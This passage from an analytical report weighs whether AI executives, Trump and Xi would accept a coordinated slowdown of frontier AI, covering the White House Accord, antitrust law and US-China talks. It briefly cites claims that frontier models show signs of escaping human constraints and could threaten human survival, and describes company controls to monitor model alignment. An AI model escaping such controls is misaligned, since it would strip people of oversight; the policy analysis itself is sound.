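| Every American and Chinese rival verifiably delays for six months | 6 | 0 | 6 |

While everyone is racing, outsiders can see only the behavior in the top row, which is the same for all three. The other rows show that A would slow down only with verification, C would slow down only if China took part, and B wouldn't slow down for anyone.

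It is harder to discourage executives from answering dishonestly. They could give their sealed tables to a neutral organisation, which would find the longest delay that all the tables support and hold everyone to it. A leader who exaggerated her willingness would then risk being held to a longer delay than she wanted. Lawyers would probably object, for reasons explained below, so an assessor may have to wait for one of the situations to occur and compare the leader's behaviour with her answer. Anthropic's partial pause in September, weeks after OpenAI's, was a rough test of this kind, although Anthropic may have been responding to its own security problems.

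### From the July statement to Amodei's plan

The employees who signed the July statement described their companies as conditional cooperators. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked for help building those tools but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Someone who opposed any slowdown in 2026 could therefore sign sincerely, as long as they wanted the option later.

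The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. The number of signatures had passed 1,200 by 30 July. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. That makes the statement better evidence of his views than a staff petition would be, although OpenAI could also have used its role to keep the wording mild.

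Amodei's essay of 12 September set a different condition for each of its three steps. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but common limits needed help from democratic governments, and limits on China needed an international agreement. The steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order.

Amodei also explained why he supported slowing down in 2026 but not in 2023. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from the extra time, whereas today's models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believed that even one or two more years of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to expect him to want a slowdown now, but it also means he would have less reason to slow down if alignment research stopped making progress.

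He put an explicit limit on his willingness to cooperate, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because otherwise China would pull ahead. He thought the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected agreement on testing models before release to be harder, and on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement harder still. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes his argument that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage. He compared such a slowdown to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent.

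### The endorsements

Amodei published the essay at 10am Eastern time. Musk reposted it an hour later with the words "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30pm that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7pm Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through, according to Berkowitz.

Altman gave the most detailed reasons of the three. He expected AI progress to remain rapid but thought it should be slower than it could be, because safety checks and monitoring are worth their significant costs. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) also quotes his view that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He promised that OpenAI, too, would admit embedded evaluators. Days before the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had said the company would support international ways of deciding when development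 should slow down or stop. He also offered to work with other frontier companies with or without government support.

Hassabis had already proposed an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to test models for national security risks. Such a body could verify a slowdown, but he did not design it to set the pace of development. The endorsements Berkowitz listed did not include one from Sundar Pichai, who can overrule Hassabis.

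Musk's three words are hard to interpret because he attached no condition or commitment to them. In an interview that summer, he had suggested that the heads of the companies meet to discuss safety, and that competitors review each other's new models for a week or two before release. He thought officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge a model, whereas rivals would have an incentive to keep each other honest. Rivals would also have an incentive to exaggerate problems, so his plan might need a neutral party to settle disputes. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down, but Musk did sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. He announced xAI that July, so signing the letter did not stop him from joining the race. That is a reason to give his later endorsement little weight until he accepts a specific limit.

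All of these leaders may also have wanted to prevent strict regulation. Members of Congress wanted to act on AI before the November elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. This motive could produce sincere cooperation, because companies that expect strict rules have good reason to agree on milder ones and keep to them.

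### Those who refused, and Nadella

Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely. He said a company would face "significant liability" if its models caused harm, and that it can take more time if it needs to.

He is right that liability encourages care, and companies sometimes delay models on their own. But the incentive weakens as the possible damage grows. A company worth $1.5 trillion that risks causing $10 trillion of damage can lose only its own value, which is at most 15% of the damage. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's reply that the law needs both liability and regulation, because neither is enough alone.

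Zuckerberg's argument also implies that there is no collective action problem. If he is right, a careful company loses nothing important when its rivals rush, and companies don't need a joint limit. An assessor could ask him how long Meta would hold back its best model for safety reasons while OpenAI and Google released theirs. Meta's own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, which says competitive pressure makes it hard for companies to slow down alone.

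Jensen Huang thinks each company should pace itself until it is confident that it has something the market will appreciate. "The market forces are already there", he said, and he saw no need for new laws because he considered innovation and safety compatible. This argument works well for faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, but less well for harm to people who are not customers, or for accidents during training, before there is a product to buy.

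Both men rejected the need for an agreement, which is different from wanting a limit that binds only other companies, so neither man's statement is evidence that he would cheat on an agreement.

Satya Nadella supported "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to who would be in charge. He wrote that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities" and wanted broad representation from other companies, countries and fields, including academia. Microsoft also has a commercial reason to worry about a group of frontier companies that excludes it. But people without that commercial interest can share his concern, and giving outsiders a role in setting the limits could meet his condition. His colleague Mustafa Suleyman agreed with the goal of developing advanced AI safely but criticised Anthropic for treating Claude too much like a person,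 which he thought increased the risks.

### David Sacks's challenge

Sacks, a former Trump administration official who in June had defended the administration's treatment of Anthropic, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. Berkowitz reports that Sacks wrote that Saturday that a refusal would prove their plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, or an election-season trick. He had already accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

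Sacks also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. This is hard to reconcile with his challenge, because two American companies would give China the same chance to catch up whether they slowed down voluntarily or because the law required it.

Sacks's challenge can help show that a company is sincere, but not that it is insincere. A company that slows down voluntarily gives something up, as OpenAI and Anthropic later did to some extent. But a company that carries on may be insincere, or it may be sincere and think its rivals are less than 2/3 likely to join it. Sacks would call it a fraud in either case. The test would be fairer if he also asked companies to publish exactly what they would do if specified rivals did the same.

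Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, accepted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. A leading company can gain from a limit that freezes everyone's position, but it usually gives up the most if the limit applies only to the most capable models. An assessor therefore needs to know how the limit would work before deciding whom it favours.

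### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The six were Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and Brockman, who signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking other systems.
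2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The agreement creates no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the agreement morally binding.

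Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports a deadline, a penalty or a limit on the pace of development. A company could satisfy all four layers and still double its pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

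That explains how Zuckerberg and Huang could sign 13 days after news reports of their opposition to a joint slowdown. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is almost exactly Zuckerberg's argument. Signing also required little of the companies, because they had already adopted several of the practices, as Deutscher points out. Refusing the president in front of their competitors might have harmed their businesses, particularly Huang's, which needs export licences to sell chips to China. And both men may have hoped that a voluntary promise would make Congress less likely to pass a law.

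Amodei could sign for a different reason. He wrote in November that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. The resemblance is only partial, because an outside auditor who visits once a year could satisfy the third layer without having an employee's access to daily work. Since the slowdown plan's author and its two most prominent opponents all signed the accord, a signature is almost no evidence that someone is willing to slow down.

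How each company carries out the accord will be more informative. An assessor can check whether the company has named its auditor, whether the auditor may publish without permission, and whether the board committee can stop a training run. Even with that power, a committee at Meta would be a weak check, because Zuckerberg controls enough votes to replace its members.

### Coding the positions

A leader's position on a slowdown has at least four parts: what he accepts, on what condition, how others could verify it, and who must move first. The table classifies seven leaders' public positions, mostly stated in September. "Not clear" means that the leader's reported statements don't establish his position on that part.

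| Leader | What he accepts | Condition | Verification | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Embedded evaluators; slower growth in capabilities; a speed limit on AI improving AI | None for evaluators; shared rules for larger limits, and no slowdown longer than the lead over China | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic for small steps, governments for large ones |
| Altman | Embedded evaluators; progress slower than it could be | None for safety work; how far he would slow down alone is not clear | Embedded evaluators and independent assessment | OpenAI need not wait for a law |
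| Hassabis | The direction of Amodei's plan; a standards body | Agreement on details | Tests by the standards body | Not clear |
| Musk | A slowdown in principle | Not clear | Reviews by competitors | Not clear; he suggested a meeting of company heads |
| Nadella | Deliberate pacing; embedded evaluators | No control by a handful of companies | Embedded evaluators | Not clear |
| Zuckerberg | Each company's own safe pace; the accord | Rejects a joint limit | The accord's outside auditor | Each company for itself |
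| Huang | Each company's own pace; the accord | Rejects a joint limit and new laws | The market; the accord's outside auditor | Each company for itself |

The coding shows that only Amodei specified how long a slowdown could last, and that none of the four leaders named a rival whose restraint would be enough for him to hold back too. Saying that "four leaders endorsed a slowdown" therefore overstates their agreement. The best questions for an interviewer to ask next are about the entries coded as unclear.

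The last column can matter as much as the others, because a group of willing leaders would never start if everyone's answer were "someone else". Lifland thinks the United States should go first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also wants AI to advance more slowly but rejects a pause, so the two disagree about the first move.

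### Antitrust law

American companies that agree to slow down may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification, and a joint pause is on its face an agreement to stop making new products.

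A good motive may not protect cooperating companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding by engineers would endanger public safety, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

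The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and tell the other developers, who should pause work on similar models until they can make them safe. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself under public pressure, and high risk if they all sign a pausing agreement. The risk is between the two if each company contracts separately with the same auditor. The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

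AI companies that cooperate do risk being sued. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a claim that the four companies had coordinated to slow down AI, possibly harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than similar public statements on the same Saturday, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel behaviour alone doesn't establish an agreement. Lawyers were also holding back much smaller kinds of cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of collaboration on security.

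Others regard the issue as an excuse. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown, and that the administration called the request "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse but still proposed a way to structure safety talks. By November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed any special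 protection.

Antitrust law can be a real obstacle or an excuse, and an assessor can often tell which it is for a particular leader. It doesn't stop a company from taking safety measures alone, and Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. A leader who cites the law to explain why his company has done nothing is therefore making an excuse. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required every developer to slow down, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Amodei has asked for such a law. A leader who blamed antitrust for the lack of a slowdown but opposed a law requiring one would be much less convincing.

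A leader who seeks only as much exemption as a particular plan needs also looks more sincere than one who asks for general immunity. Lawfare suggests a safe harbour modelled on the existing one for sharing cybersecurity information, or new federal guidance saying that courts should judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A company could also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, although a favourable reply wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

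Congress has started with information sharing, a narrower step than a slowdown. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records a Senate bill of 23 July on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. The House version has five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP. Permission to share warnings would help companies judge when to slow down, but wouldn't by itself let them agree to slow down.

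### What OpenAI and Anthropic would limit

By December the two companies most open to slowing down still disagreed about what the limit should be. Anthropic's main proposal restricts how soon a company may use a new model to improve the next one. A legally required wait of 90 days would allow at most four such steps a year, and Anthropic's own trial wait of 14 days would allow 26. Neither wait limits how capable the models can become.

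Altman and Brockman, by contrast, suggested limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would not stop companies from racing to reach them. A leader could reasonably accept one kind of limit and reject the other, so asking "Would you slow down?" misses an important part of the disagreement.

A ceiling also requires a measure of capability. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that the whole industry use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A score of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is available early in training. But scores depend on the text used and on how each model divides it into pieces, so companies would have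 to agree on both. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions, so a limit based only on perplexity could miss the kind of progress that worried Amodei in September.

Anthropic's wait doesn't require measuring capability on a single scale, but somebody must still decide which models are advanced enough to trigger it. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the two companies now share data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree about how to measure this and when to slow down.

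Sharing the data is a real step toward cooperation, because each company gives a close competitor information it could use. The data could also help both companies check compliance with a future agreement. Without an agreement, sharing it might make the race more dangerous, as it does in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because a company that learns its lead is small may decide that being careful would let its competitor overtake it.

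## How national leaders view the danger and cooperation

Under Amodei's plan, American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese companies allows, unless the two governments agree on limits for both countries. Any such agreement depends mainly on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. In September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, and in November he said he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. Xi has repeatedly said AI must stay under human control. Neither man appears to have named a limit on AI development he would accept, so anyone assessing their positions has to rely mostly on short remarks and official texts.

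### Reading official texts

Of the many statements made on behalf of the US government, a signed executive order carries the most weight because agencies must obey it. White House fact sheets come next, since staff check their wording. Trump's posts and answers to reporters are better evidence of what he thinks that day, but they aren't binding. Cabinet members may be describing their own department's preferences. For example, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences he had voiced with the Commerce Secretary over chip restrictions.

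Chinese texts have a clearer ranking:

| Text | Who answers for it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi | Xi | The line officials must follow |
| Foreign ministry account of a meeting | The ministry, for the leadership | What Beijing wants on record |
| Minister's signed article | The minister | That ministry's concerns |
| Essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | The editors | Ideas the Party wants officials to discuss |
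| *Global Times* article | Editors of a state-run newspaper | How state media promote policy |
| Scholar's essay | The scholar | The range of permitted opinion |

Chinese officials repeat approved phrases for years, so a change in a phrase is more informative than the phrase itself. A government committee put "always under human control" into its AI ethics guidelines in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Xi used the same words in Washington in September 2026, with a hope that AI would serve people's well-being, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He used them again in Shenzhen in November, this time with a call to prevent AI's risks. Adding that call is a small step towards talking about danger, but two sentences are too few to establish a trend.

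Translators can also create differences that don't exist in Chinese, which has one word, *anquan*, for both "security" and "safety". Xi speaks of "security risks" in the foreign ministry's English account of the Shenzhen talks, reprinted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), but of "safety risks" in the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

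Two governments' accounts of the same meeting usually differ because each writes for its own public. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates, but the main Chinese account did not name them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Leaders may also have discussed a subject that the accounts omit. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, neither side's account of that meeting explicitly mentioned the two countries' competition over technology. Days later, a Chinese spokesman said the presidents had discussed AI and agreed to hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

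### Trump from September to November

On 10 September, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried about losing to China and put the American lead at about a year, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

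Three days later in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", but also said, "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that." ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) notes that he didn't specify which rules he would support.

Trump went much further on 14 September, when he called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes his claim that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". This is Trump's account of Xi's position, and it is hard to reconcile with what Xi said publicly ten days later.

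Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that American and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue under Trump. Biden's officials had met Chinese ones in Geneva in May 2024. Xi was in Washington that day for a summit, where he urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

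The summit still led the White House to announce a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November. Both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). According to China's account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi also said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

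Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation. According to Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin*, Trump said at a press conference in Washington the day after the trip ended that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". He gave no details.

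### Belief, politics or wording

Trump may have started to believe in the danger, responded to political pressure, or changed only his language.

There is little evidence that Trump's beliefs changed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes his most worried remark about superintelligence, "It may be too super", which could easily be a joke. He does not appear to have withdrawn the word "hoax". The Hugging Face attack and the warnings from Anthropic's staff came before he used it, so he would have needed some later reason to change his mind.

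Trump has never treated AI as harmless, though. His Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models offline in June over their hacking ability, and in September he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He accepts that AI poses a level 1 danger on the severity scale used earlier, but denies that it poses a level 3 danger.

Diplomacy fits the timing of Trump's mention of joint guardrails better than political pressure at home does. He had just met Xi, and a president in that position wants an agreement to announce. Geo News describes a growing backlash among voters, and most Americans opposed new AI data centres. But Trump took his hardest line seven weeks before the November elections, when he most needed those voters, and mentioned joint guardrails more than two weeks after the elections.

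Much of the apparent change was in wording. Trump had already said "guardrails" in Ireland, and he had agreed to an AI dialogue in May, well before the hoax post. The May talks on AI ended with nothing signed, as Stan (2026) recalled in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order also gave regulators 60 days to define the term. The definition limits nothing by itself, but it could matter later if it determines which systems a law covers.

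The incident channel is more than a change of wording, because officials on both sides have to run it. So Trump probably still dismisses the risk of extinction but will cooperate with Xi on narrow measures that don't slow American companies. The White House Accord he signed in September doesn't slow them either. An assessor should raise the estimate of his willingness to cooperate if he accepts a measure that would reduce the United States' lead.

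### Two accounts of the Shenzhen talks

The Chinese government published written accounts of the November meeting. The American account of what the leaders agreed about AI comes from what Trump and Bessent said on 20 November.

| Subject | Chinese written accounts | Trump and Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI | Xi said both countries should keep AI under human control | Trump mentioned "some joint guardrails" |
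| Military decisions | No mention | Bessent said humans must always be involved |
| Cooperation on AI | Trump wanted more of it, in the ministry's account but not Xinhua's | Bessent said American companies must keep their lead |
| Chips | No mention | Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy |
| Next step | An action plan for the whole relationship, with no AI measure named | Bessent spoke of a final summit, due in mid-December |

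The accounts don't contradict each other, but they have very little in common. In the ministry's English text, Trump talks about "super intelligence" and Xi about "AI". The White House had said in September that both sides agreed to use Trump's term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

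The most important difference concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These rules differ, since a drone that chose a single target by itself would break the first but perhaps not the second. Being "involved" also doesn't necessarily mean making the decision, since an officer who has a few seconds to approve a list of targets is involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

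Neither the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the talks nor Xinhua's mentions any agreement on military decisions. Xi may have agreed in conversation but not wanted to be held to it, or Bessent may have reported Xi's general remark about human control as a specific promise. In November 2024, both governments put in writing that Xi and Joe Biden had agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Since Chinese diplomats are willing to publish such a commitment, its absence in 2026 is more significant. The reported agreement is weak evidence of what Xi would accept until China confirms it.

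### The *Qiushi* essay

Three days before the Shenzhen talks, *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. Party publications often use pen names for collective work, so Qing Yuan may not be one person. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

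Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. His judgement is mainly about the outlet, because China's official AI safety framework had already listed loss of control as a risk since 2024. That framework was a technical document, while *Qiushi* is required reading for many officials. As jacquesthibs points out, some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress.

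The warning is one sentence near the end of a long paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan writes more about unequal access to AI and the failings of international institutions, and criticises "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. The essay recommends leaving room for innovation while drawing red lines on safety, and does not propose slowing development.

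Because rival powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan also proposes a modest start to cooperation, on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Success there might build trust, but it wouldn't show whether either country would let the other inspect a training run. The French governance expert Nicolas Miailhe suggests a more relevant first step in 澎湃新闻's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), an interview with a Shanghai news site. He wants the two countries to agree on minimum rules against loss of control and malicious use, and to begin by monitoring and responding to incidents. The channel announced in September is much closer to his plan than to Qing Yuan's.

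### What the texts show about Xi

Qing Yuan twice quotes a speech Xi gave in Shanghai in July. In those quotes, Xi says that AI brings enormous opportunities and challenges for governance, and that it should promote shared prosperity and security. The sentence about human survival is Qing Yuan's own. *Qiushi*'s editors would have been very unlikely to print it if they thought Xi found the idea absurd, so the essay is fair evidence that he tolerates such talk, but much weaker evidence that he agrees with it.

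His own phrase is ambiguous, because a leader who wants AI to remain under human control might fear that AI will escape everyone's control, or that companies, criminals or foreigners will use it against the Party. Other officials have emphasized the second worry. In an article on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order. He named two American models as dangers to China's infrastructure. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing had dismissed the week's warnings about extinction as "fearmongering" and that its more immediate fear was of people using AI to tear society apart.

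Xi raised the subject with Trump at two summits in eight weeks, which suggests he considers it important. But China has other reasons to call for safeguards. It wants to lead global rule-making, and it has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it might gain from limits on both countries.

China's leaders also want speed. Chen called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". Under a plan from August 2025, the government wants AI agents and devices to be in use across more than 70% of key sectors by 2027. That target is for the spread of AI, which could continue even if companies stopped building more capable models. But state media celebrate capability too. In the *Global Times* article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) used Kimi K3, which they called the largest open model in the world, as an example of governance built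 on "strength at home". According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Xi were alarmed by recursive self-improvement, regulators would probably discourage such talk.

On this evidence, Xi probably regards loss of control as a real risk, but his estimate of its likelihood is unknown. He has publicly offered to communicate and coordinate, which falls well short of offering to limit Chinese companies.

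### Congress, the European Union and Britain

Members of Congress disagree more openly than Trump's officials do. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2025 requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to a federal testing programme before deploying them. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal rules. More legislators called for limits in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026).

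Votes are better evidence than proposals, but there have been few of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators had many reasons, including child safety and states' rights, so the vote doesn't show that all 99 feared catastrophe.

Constantin reports that the European Commission called for global rules before the September summit. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the main risks developers should assess, alongside weapons, hacking and manipulation. But Europe has few frontier companies, so it has little to lose from a joint slowdown. Its support is therefore weaker evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices than the same position would be from Washington or Beijing. The Commission has also become more worried about competitiveness, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying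 some of the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain has since put more emphasis on growth and national security. In February 2025 it declined, along with the United States, to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute still studies loss of control, so the new name doesn't mean Britain has stopped taking the danger seriously.

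### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in Ireland. The most persuasive version of this argument is that a country with much better AI could break into its rivals' computers and design better weapons, and might keep that advantage permanently. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks. Chinese companies' enthusiasm for self-improving AI gives the argument some support.

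The effect of a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. If American companies made progress at two-thirds of their normal speed while Chinese companies continued as before, the United States would lose one month of its lead every three months. If Trump is right that the lead is a year, eight months of it would remain after a year. A three-month lead would be gone after nine months.

Chinese writers think the gap between Chinese and American models is closing. In a September essay, Zhou Li noted that Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models in one independent comparison, ahead of one of Anthropic's. Public rankings probably understate the American lead, because companies such as Anthropic hold back some of their strongest models. The rankings might also overstate the lead in particular skills, where a Chinese model can be ahead.

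The lead isn't fixed either. Bessent thought China was probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. Three days before the Shenzhen talks, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. If those controls work, they give the United States time it could use to work on safety. But they also make an agreement harder, since Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back, and Qing Yuan blames them for the collapse of trust.

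A joint slowdown would avoid the problem only if each country could check that the other was complying. Miailhe accepts much of the objection, saying that as long as one side refuses to be bound, the others have little incentive to slow down alone. Inspectors could count chips and measure the electricity that large data centres use, since both are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell from outside whether those chips are training a new model or serving customers. Neither summit produced any agreement on inspection, so American and Chinese leaders each have good grounds to doubt that the other country would comply.

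The remaining reply is that both countries would lose if AI escaped control. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because they value AI for competition. Trump can say that whoever wins AI wins because he dismisses the possibility that the winner's own AI might destroy the winner. If he took that possibility seriously, he would have a reason to prefer a joint slowdown to victory. He would also need a way to verify what China was doing, as in the assurance game described earlier.

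## Combining the evidence into an assessment

A joint limit on AI would need the consent of Trump, Xi and most of the people who run the leading companies, and the evidence about them is very uneven. Musk has warned about the danger for years, but he named no limit when he endorsed a slowdown in September. Zuckerberg has taken a clear position on a slowdown but has said much less about the danger. An assessor combining this evidence has to make clear how thin some of it is.

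### One decision, four columns

We assess whether each company or government would accept a six-month delay in frontier training if every leading American and Chinese developer verifiably did the same.

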